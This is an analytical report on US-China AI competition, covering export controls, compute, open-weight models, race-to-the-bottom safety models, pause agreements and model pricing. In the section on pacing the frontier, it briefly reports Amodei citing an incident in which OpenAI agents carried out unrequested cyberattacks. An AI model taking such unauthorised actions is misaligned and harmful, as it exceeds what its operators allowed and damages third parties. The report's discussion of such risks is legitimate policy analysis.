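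In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), Ding argues that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, so assessments that count inventions overstate its long-term strength. On this view, the United States should put more effort into training ordinary engineers and helping firms adopt AI, and less into guarding each breakthrough.

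The Chinese government is working on the same problem through its "AI Plus" programme, which Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes as an effort to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. The plan, published in August 2025, aims for AI agents and other new applications to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Meeting these targets wouldn't guarantee useful adoption, since an office can install an AI agent and carry on working as before.

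Chips matter for adoption as well as for training, because every answer a model gives takes computing power. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, quotes a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business as saying in May 2025 that tighter American export controls would widen the adoption gap in the short term. A country could therefore have good models and willing customers but too few chips to serve them.

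Ding's argument applies best if AI progress remains gradual enough for followers to keep up, because adoption needs time to matter. His historical cases took decades. If one country's AI began to automate research and left every rival far behind within 18 months, a slow-building advantage in training engineers would come too late.

Spread also makes dangerous capabilities available to more people. Abiri warns that frontier models will be able to guide groups with modest resources through making a pathogen more virulent, producing its DNA and spreading it through the air. Proposed safeguards include screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing models for such risks before release. In hacking, open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives software makers some time to fix flaws first if they get early access to the closed models.

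### Who has the chips

The United States has much more AI computing power than China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world total and Chinese operators may have hidden some machines.

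The gap between America and China could grow. CryptoNewz's *Anthropic Outlines 3 Measures to Keep US Ahead of China in AI* reports that Anthropic's paper on competition with China cites a projection in which America has 11 times China's AI compute. Anthropic argues that the right policies could secure America a lead of 12 to 24 months.

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, five times as much compute is worth about 11 months of progress, and 11 times as much is worth 16 months. China's lag at the frontier has usually been shorter than that. One explanation is that Chinese companies copy others or use compute efficiently enough to make up part of the difference. Another is that national compute totals are a poor measure of what one company can use, because American data centres serve customers worldwide and Chinese companies have rented chips abroad.

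### Chip export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It has since expanded the controls "in fits and starts", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule.

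According to the law firm Fenwick, the US government began allowing some chip sales to approved users in China in January 2026, with conditions on who could use the chips remotely. But in May it issued guidance reminding exporters that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries also need a licence, a requirement dating from November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm.

Limits on chip shipments left companies free to rent chips they couldn't buy. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits by using data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under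 an American arms embargo.

The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At a realistic 400 trillion operations per second each, that many chips would take about four years to train a model as large as Llama 3.1-405B. Linked data centres count together towards the limit. Chinese companies could still rent smaller numbers of chips in data centres that aren't connected, which would help them serve customers but would not support one large training run.

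AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of SemiAnalysis's research, reports that $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off those companies' access. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more models at home and use foreign data centres to run them. The rule's effect on Chinese models will take longer to appear, because those released by early December were already in development before the rule.

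### What the controls have achieved

Chinese executives have said that the controls hurt. CSIS quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying in July 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on chip shipments and had never been money. This is good evidence because Liang had little to gain by exaggerating how well American policy was working, although a complaint might encourage Washington to relax it.

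CSIS also reports Liang's estimate that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power to get the same results, and attributes this to the chip restrictions. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed sixfold each year, this handicap equals about five to nine months of algorithmic progress, close to China's measured lag. But weaker training methods or poorer data could cause the same handicap, and more chips would not fix those problems.

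Smuggling and other routes around the rules have weakened the export controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip and its supporting equipment draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. This many chips in China could mean that the controls are useless, which would be a reason to drop them, or that governments have enforced them badly, which would be a reason to enforce them better.

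Critics argue that export controls also encourage China to build substitutes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years. Chinese chipmakers that might have struggled to compete with Nvidia gain customers who have no alternative, and can use the revenue and feedback to improve their next chips. Software developers then write more programs for Chinese chips, which weakens one of Nvidia's main advantages.

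Huang has an obvious interest in selling to China, but the mechanism is plausible. The same pressure may also encourage efficient algorithms. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writes that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. Chow attributes China's later progress partly to better algorithms. Yet China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that America still allowed. Export controls probably sped up China's shift to domestic chips but didn't cause all of it. Whether the controls benefit the United States depends on whether China loses more computing power now than it gains later from better domestic chips.

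So far the loss appears larger. Chhabra told the Senate that compute was the only major resource in which China meaningfully lagged, and that it struggled particularly to make enough AI chips. Chhabra's company supports the controls, but the Chinese executives' complaints are consistent with this assessment.

China can also apply pressure. Akimitsu reports that China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need. China required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that a higher price hardly matters, but a manufacturer that can't get any may have to stop production.

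Each side can therefore bargain with its controls. In late 2025 the United States agreed to suspend for one year a rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already under those restrictions. In exchange, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China suspended new controls on rare earths, which are metals used in electronics and magnets. A policy intended to preserve a technological lead may not last long if governments can trade it away.

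### Distillation and open-weight models

Anthropic's paper on competition with China describes two possible futures for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead in the quality, use and worldwide sale of AI. In the other, China is close to the frontier because American policymakers failed to tighten chip controls and stop distillation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028* quotes Anthropic's claim that Chinese companies have stayed near the frontier by using loopholes in the export controls and copying American models.

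If copying were that important, reducing it would do more for the leader than slowing the follower's hardware. Gan compares the two in a scenario where the leader spends all its extra time on a pause for safety research. Halving the follower's rate of copying lowers the chance of a worldwide catastrophe by 11 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for halving the growth of its research capacity, as chip controls might. This comparison doesn't include how hard each measure would be, and no government has shown it can halve distillation.

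Open-weight models pose a different problem because their developers give them away. After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, policymakers in Washington debated whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Chow reports that they also faced questions about how tightly to control access to American frontier models and how to get other countries to adopt American AI.

A US ban on Chinese models could reduce American dependence on Chinese developers and keep models with hidden flaws out of sensitive systems. But the models would remain just as capable, and people in other countries could still use them. American firms would lose cheap models that their foreign competitors still had. A ban would also be hard to enforce against copies that people had already downloaded. The US government considered a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source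 AI* (2026).

American companies may provide an alternative. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo in December 2026. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) noted at the time that Amazon's chief executive had said customers were worried about long-term dependence on China. Ergo's licence requires some users to share revenue with Amazon. Lambert considers it a crucial question whether such licences earn enough to keep American developers releasing open models.

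American export controls now apply more to chips than to models. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its special export category for model weights. The government can still restrict the hardware a company uses to train a model, but it has dropped a means of controlling the model itself.

### Whether a lead buys time for caution

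Governments often want a lead so that they have time to be careful. A country far ahead can spend months testing a dangerous system, while one with a close rival may fear that any delay will let the rival win. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presented the first formal model of this problem.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

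Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly what its victory is worth. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to cut corners as long as the second amount is at least as large, so the leader can choose safety up to

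$$s=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows 80% safety and a lead of 0.1 only 20%. A lead of 0.5 or more removes the danger, because the leader can then be perfectly safe. Close competition is therefore dangerous in this model, because concentration is what lets the leader be cautious.

Information can make the race more dangerous. The next table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's equilibrium formulas, for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

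| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose a moderate or high level of safety. Once two teams know both capabilities, a close race puts strong pressure on both teams to cut safety. Adding teams also raises the risk. When no team knows any capability, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety they choose, unless their incentives were already more than enough to make them choose perfect safety.

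In the model, the smallest advantage wins everything. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, examines how risk depends on what countries know about one another and on how decisive the race is. To see why decisiveness matters, suppose two equally capable countries have enmity of 1. If giving up ten percentage points of safety raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, both countries settle at 50% safety. If it raises the chance only to 55%, neither gains by cutting safety.

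Whether revealing capabilities is wise therefore depends on what governments learn and what they think winning would bring. A leading country can be reassured to learn that it is far ahead, but if two rivals learn that they are level, both may be frightened. Outside evaluations that help countries trust one another could also show them how close the race is.

### Why a fragile lead changes the argument

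Abiri argues against the idea that governments should give up safety rules to stay ahead, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". The idea assumes that moving faster creates a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation a great deal, and that getting ahead makes the country safer. If capabilities spread within months, the country soon loses its lead but may go without safety rules for years. Its rivals also get the dangerous capabilities that its companies rushed to build.

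Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and draws much of the evidence from environmental law. One review Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is evidence that regulation does not always badly damage an industry, but it is weaker evidence about AI, where the leader's whole advantage could be no longer than a few months of testing.

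Supporters of faster development worry about losing the advantage in AI to an authoritarian government. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The next month, OpenAI said in a submission to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

A better reply to Abiri is that even a short lead can be valuable. If AI research accelerates sharply, a country that starts six months ahead could briefly have a huge advantage. Abiri's evidence that gaps have closed within months comes from a period without such an acceleration. But this possibility also strengthens the case for caution, because a country that cuts safety to win that race would build its most powerful systems with the least care.

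### Proposals to slow the frontier

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed using some of the lead for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI was starting to speed up its own development, and pointed to an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

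Under the plan, AI companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law prevented such coordination. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and check that they complied. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

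In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also limit how quickly AI could improve itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

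Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei as answering the worry about China by arguing that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei asks Congress to pass the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills. The Chip Security bill would require exporters to ensure that advanced chips can report their location.

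In the simple version of Gan's model, a leader that stopped completely for three months would lose about two-fifths of its advantage over a follower six months behind. It would then need about five months at its old pace to regain half of what it lost. The developer would lose less under Amodei's proposal, because it could keep working with older models during the wait.

A rule that makes one country's AI safer can still raise the risk worldwide. The full version of Gan's model includes a rule, much like Amodei's, that requires researchers to use an AI model from several months earlier. The rule lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But when a less careful foreign follower is racing, it raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and this lets the follower catch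 up using systems that have had less safety research.

A different domestic rule works much better in the same model. If the leader spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout, the worldwide chance of catastrophe falls to 41%. All these results assume the danger ends when the first country completes its programme, and the high baseline risk comes from a scenario rather than a measurement. The results support Amodei's view that domestic limits need to go together with foreign policy, but also suggest that the proposed waiting period is a poor rule if China keeps racing.

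In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of technology companies, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions who should be in charge. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive called for limits. A slower pace could protect its position. Legislation would partly answer this objection because a government would enforce the rules, but a company that helps write them can still favour itself.

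### How long an agreement could last

Two rivals could slow down together, so that neither gains on the other. In Gan's scenario, if both countries pause for 12 months and continue safety research, the worldwide chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 27%. A pause by the leader alone lowers it almost as much, to 29%, but the follower would overtake if that pause lasted longer than 12 months.

Each country would still be tempted to cheat. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and its rival doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of detection in time reaches about 32%, because the cheater's expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for complying.

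The leader has to detect cheating before the follower catches up, and this gets harder as the pause goes on. Neither country's AI improves, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A secret project that starts two years into the pause has much more computing power than one that starts on the first day, so it reaches the leader's frozen level sooner. Inspectors then have less time to detect it, and each country has to spend more on monitoring.

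| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Payoff from the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, so both countries prefer the agreement until month 18.9, when its payoff falls to that level. By then, the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. The capability gap hasn't changed, so a government watching only the gap would miss the growing danger.

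Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, but if the cost doubles, no agreement can start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after it detects cheating, the agreement holds only to month 10.9. It also holds only to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. If both countries promise to do the same amount of safety research and inspectors check that they do, the agreement holds to month 25.5.

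Agreements are harder between countries with similar resources. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap. No agreement can therefore start at Gan's standard monitoring cost, though one could at half that cost. Chip controls that keep a follower short of compute may make an agreement easier to maintain, while the spread of chips and research skills makes it harder.

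The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose to illustrate the mechanism. With the much higher risks used elsewhere in the scenario, an agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, the leader would rather let a rival cheat than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond isn't credible. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, which on Gan's assumptions would need much cheaper monitoring or limits on the growth of compute. The United States and China have taken a smaller step, and Amodei's November essay welcomes White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

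### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no company close to the frontier, and the number that have one has fallen. Akimitsu measures concentration by the nationality of the organisations that produce frontier models, using the same index as for lithography. The index rose from about 2,977 in 2023, equivalent to 3.4 countries with equal shares, to about 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to 1.8. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July, so it could change considerably.

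In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample, American ones 68, and the rest of the world 17. These counts include many models below the very top of the frontier, where American companies have always led. Concentration among individual developers stayed low, so customers can choose from many companies, though in practice only from China and the United States.

When a country depends on closed models, the supplier's government gains influence over it, because that government can order the company to cut off access. Depending on American chips creates the same problem. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials feared that chips sent there might end up in China. American companies operating there can avoid the requirement, but many local ones can't, so a local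 cloud company may have to wait for permission to buy the same chips that its American competitor can import.

Open-weight models offer a country some protection if its relations with the developer's country break down, but it still depends on others for better versions. Mozilla reported that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of them. If those companies stopped publishing weights, much of the world would keep its current models but fall further behind each year.

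Running a downloaded model is also easier than training one. Mozilla finds that the best model that fits on a single server scores about ten points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one that fits on a single chip scores about 23 points below. A university hospital could run the server model without sending patient records abroad. Farmers in East Africa already diagnose cassava diseases with a much smaller model that runs on a phone without an internet connection.

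Some countries also train their own models. A group of public institutions in Switzerland trained one on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Such a project gives a country trained staff and a model suited to its languages and laws, even if the model stays well behind the frontier. Such a model is good enough for many public services, but a country that needs to find flaws in its software before foreign attackers do may still have to ask an American company for access to the company's best model.

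## What each pattern means for AI companies and their customers

A company with the best model can charge extra for it only until customers prefer a cheaper model that is nearly as good. Some customers may pay much more for a slightly better model, while others may pay almost nothing extra.

### How a quality gap sets prices

Suppose a completed task is worth $10 to a customer and a failed attempt is worth nothing. A follower's model succeeds 90% of the time, so each attempt is worth $9 on average. The follower sells attempts at cost. The leader's model succeeds 95% of the time, so each attempt is worth $9.50 on average. The leader can charge at most $0.50 more per attempt than the follower, because at any higher price the customer does better with the follower's model.

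The premium rises when mistakes do damage. If *q*<sub>L</sub> and *q*<sub>F</sub> are the two success rates, *V* is the value of a success and *H* is the harm from a failure, the largest possible premium is

$$(q_L - q_F)\,(V + H)$$

If a failure costs the customer $50, an attempt is worth $4 with the follower's model and $7 with the leader's, so the leader can charge up to $3 more per attempt than the follower. If a failure costs $100, the follower's model loses the customer $1 per attempt on average, so nobody would use it even for free. The leader then has no competitor and can charge up to $4.50 per attempt.

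| Situation | Most the leader can charge per attempt |
|---|---|
| Failures do no harm | Follower's price plus $0.50 |
| A failure costs $50 | Follower's price plus $3.00 |
| A failure costs $100 | $4.50 |
| Only the leader can do the task, and failures do no harm | $9.50 |
| The customer can spot failures for free and try again | Follower's price plus 6% |
| Failures do no harm, but leaving the leader costs $0.50 a task | Follower's price plus $1.00 |

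Customers who can easily check results need the leader much less. A programmer can test code and ask for another attempt if it fails. If failures are random, 100 successes take about 111 attempts with the follower's model and 105 with the leader's, so the leader's model is worth only 6% more per attempt.

When only the leader's model can do a task, its main competitor may be a person. If the task is worth $10 to a customer and someone already does it reliably for $6, the customer gains $4, and the leader can charge no more than $5.50.

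Switching costs protect a supplier even after it loses its lead in quality. Suppose changing models would cost a firm $5,000 in rewriting instructions and retesting software, and the firm runs 10,000 tasks before it next reviews its choice. The switching cost lets its current supplier charge up to $0.50 more per task than it otherwise could. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes models as fairly sticky and notes that many users set up an open model once and never replace it.

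Some software makes switching between AI models easier. GitHub's Copilot Fusion divides programming work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Copilot Fusion scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 at half the cost per task.

A leader's premium on any one task also shrinks as models improve. If the two success rates rise to 99% and 99.5%, the $0.50 premium becomes $0.05. To keep its prices up, the leader has to find tasks that followers' models can't yet do, and Lambert thinks the companies with the best closed models keep finding such tasks.

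### What customers pay

The price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen fast, though estimates of the rate differ. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of the cheapest model with GPT-4's benchmark scores fell about 1,000-fold in two years, or about 32-fold a year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* reports a 30-fold fall in cost per task in the year to August 2026. But Mozilla estimates that the price of GPT-4-class models fell 60-fold in 45 months, or only about threefold a year.

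Part of the difference probably comes from how each source decides which models are as good as GPT-4. A small new model can match GPT-4's test scores but do worse at ordinary work, and including such models makes the fall in prices look steeper. Demirer and colleagues also track only the price of the text a customer sends, while Mozilla combines it with the price of the model's answers.

Customers have used much of the saving to buy better models. Demirer and colleagues found that during 2025 the average price per million tokens stayed near $1 for input and between $2 and $4 for output. Over that year, the token-weighted median score of the models customers used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

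Competition can also cut prices at the frontier within days. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that near-frontier capability had become two to three times cheaper in eight days as rivals launched new models. The next table shows what customers then paid per task on its index. The Kimi K3 figure comes from Artificial Analysis (2026) on the same day.

| Model | Type | Score | Cost per task |
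|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Open-weight | 57 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | Closed | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Open-weight | 51 | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | Closed | 51 | $0.21 |

Fable 5 cost $1.71 more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored one point higher. If each point meant one more success per hundred tasks, which is only roughly true, Fable 5 would be worth the extra cost when a success was worth at least $171 more than a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.10 more per task than Kimi K3 and scored two points higher, so it would be worth the extra cost when that difference was at least $5.

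Few customers bought the most expensive model. Tunguz, an investor, cites Ramp data on business spending in which Fable 5 accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11% of spending on Anthropic a month after launch.

By November, OpenAI had again cut the price of near-frontier capability. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra, which had tied for first place in September, at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about $0.50 per task if GPT-6 Astra still cost close to the $3.26 measured earlier. OpenAI also priced its best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, 20% below its predecessor.

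By the end of October 2026, closed models had become the most capable option at almost every budget. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), an analysis by a data company, found that an open-weight model was the most capable option at 41% of budgets in June but only 3% by the end of October. In September, Artificial Analysis listed Z.ai among the four companies with the best score for some cost per task. By November, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta remained on that list.

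Open-weight models are still much cheaper per token. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 list prices, finds that the median closed model costs 5.6 times as much as the median open-weight one, with no clear change in the ratio since 2023. But the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task, and that token efficiency was one of Astra's main strengths.

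### Why many customers passed over cheaper models

In 2025 most customers paid for closed models even when a cheaper open one scored higher. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied purchases through OpenRouter. Closed models cost six times as much on average and scored only about 10% higher, but they accounted for 80% of the tokens and more than 95% of the revenue.

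Nagle and Yue then identified every closed model that was both worse and more expensive than some open one, and calculated what its users would have saved by switching. The savings were 57% to 80% of OpenRouter's revenue. For the whole market for model access, their preferred estimate of the savings was $24.8 billion in 2025, within a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. They suggest that users may stay with these closed models because of switching costs, trust in familiar brands, wariness of foreign models or lack of information, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

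Some of the $24.8 billion was probably never available, because public benchmarks overstate the ability of open-weight models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October 2026 so that 60% of it used private questions or answers, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. A customer who tried an open-weight and a closed model on real work in 2025 may have had good reason to pay for the closed one, even if its published score was lower.

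Customers who run an open-weight model also have to do work that a closed developer would do for them. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. When asked about obstacles, 27% named infrastructure costs, 23% difficult deployment, and 17% performance. Closed models also typically come with the security certifications that hospitals and large companies require.

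Firms tended to settle on one main model. Demirer and colleagues found in Microsoft's data that about half of firms used more than one model by mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier. Most of those firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model, which suggests they were trying alternatives rather than dividing tasks between models.

OpenRouter's customers have since moved heavily towards open models. Open models' share of tokens rose to 45% in August 2025 and fell back to 25% by December. But Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models alone had about 66% in July 2026. The next month, according to Mozilla, DeepSeek became the first developer of open models to lead the service in requests.

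Revenue has probably shifted toward open models much less than usage has. If open models handle two-thirds of the tokens at a sixth of the price, closed models collect three-quarters of the money. OpenRouter's customers are also disproportionately start-ups and programmers, who can change models more easily than a bank can.

Even customers who never switch can benefit from having the option. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that when a cheap open model appears, customers with the most valuable work stay with the premium supplier, those with the least valuable work leave, and the supplier cuts prices for those in between. Similarly, The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that business customers at a September 2026 conference said open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were helping them control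 their spending.

### Market shares from chips to applications

Competition is much weaker in chip supply than in model sales. The table uses Akimitsu's figures for 2025 and 2026 and the same concentration index as for lithography. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

| Layer | Largest share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
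| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI chips | Nvidia, about 86% | At least 7,400 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | Three largest firms together, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | One developer, 19% | About 1,150 |
| Applications | Varies by use | – |

The score for models is probably too low. It counts tokens on OpenRouter, where cheap models have a large share, and leaves out subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI and Anthropic each took 40% of the industry's revenue, the score would be at least 3,200. Cloutier and colleagues call the two companies a duopoly, and report that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026.

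Applications have no meaningful overall score, because a tool for lawyers doesn't compete with one for programmers. In the data Demirer and colleagues studied, no model led in every use, and leadership could change quickly. Programmers on OpenRouter preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025. A company that makes an application can change the model inside it without customers noticing, but it may have to compete with the company that supplies the model. Anthropic, for instance, sells both a coding agent, Claude Code, and access to the models that rival coding tools use.

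Nvidia's results show how much money goes to chip suppliers. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the company had quarterly net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Nvidia's data-centre sales in a single quarter therefore nearly equalled a year of that spending.

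The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because chips last for years, AI spending is growing quickly, and companies such as Meta also use chips for their own advertising and social networks. Still, investors and other businesses must be paying for many of the chips that AI customers don't yet pay for. Nvidia can't sustain its profits unless those customers' spending catches up.

An example shows why profits gather where there is least competition. Suppose customers have ten million tasks, with values spread evenly between $0 and $10. The chips for each task cost $2 to supply, and running a model on them adds no further cost. If many firms compete in both chips and models, the price falls to $2 and customers pay for every task worth more than that.

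| Competition | Price per task | Tasks sold | Chip profit | Model profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many chipmakers, many developers | $2 | 8 million | $0 | $0 | $32 million |
| One chipmaker, many developers | $6 | 4 million | $16 million | $0 | $8 million |
| Many chipmakers, one developer | $6 | 4 million | $0 | $16 million | $8 million |
| One chipmaker, one developer | $8 | 2 million | $8 million | $4 million | $2 million |

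In the second row, competition between developers does not help customers much, because the chipmaker raises its price and takes the profit that the developers lose by competing. Two separate monopolies are even worse for customers, since each adds its own markup. Akimitsu traces this result to the economist Joseph Spengler, who showed in 1950 that a chain of monopolies charges more and sells less than a single merged firm.

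Today's industry is closest to the second row, though Nvidia is not a complete monopoly. Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, which limits what Nvidia can charge them.

### Whether models become commodities

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) that the market for models tends towards concentration, even though competition has been fierce. Training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little, so the largest developer can spread the training cost over the most customers. One general model can also serve programmers, doctors and teachers, which spreads the cost across many industries. A developer that owns data centres and popular applications can favour its own products or shut out rivals.

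Size can give a developer a large advantage. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and running each task costs $0.10. A developer that runs ten billion tasks breaks even at $0.20 a task, while one that runs one billion has to charge $1.10. Between those prices, the larger developer would profit and the smaller one would lose money, even if their models were equally good.

The opposing argument became famous through a leaked 2023 Google memo, "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", which Nagle and Yue discuss. If anyone can copy a capability within months, customers will buy it from the cheapest seller, as they do with electricity or steel.

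The business of running open-weight models already works much like this. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies that ran models for others in late 2025, up from 27 about a year earlier. Some models were available from more than 20 companies. Weighted by use, open models' prices changed in 10.5% of weeks, compared with 0.9% for closed models. But the number of developers of closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December, so competition to run models grew much faster than competition to build closed ones.

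Commodity prices could lead to concentration. If two developers with equally good models cut their price to the $0.10 it costs to run a task, neither recovers the $1 billion it spent on training. One may then stop building new models, which would let the other raise its prices.

Open-weight developers face this problem most directly, because other companies can sell these developers' models without sharing the training costs. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must expect later benefits. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi) suggests that Chinese open models may depend on distillation from closed ones and on state support, though outsiders can't tell how much state support they receive. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor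 of 2.3 to 4.6, the first list-price increase for open models that Mozilla recorded.

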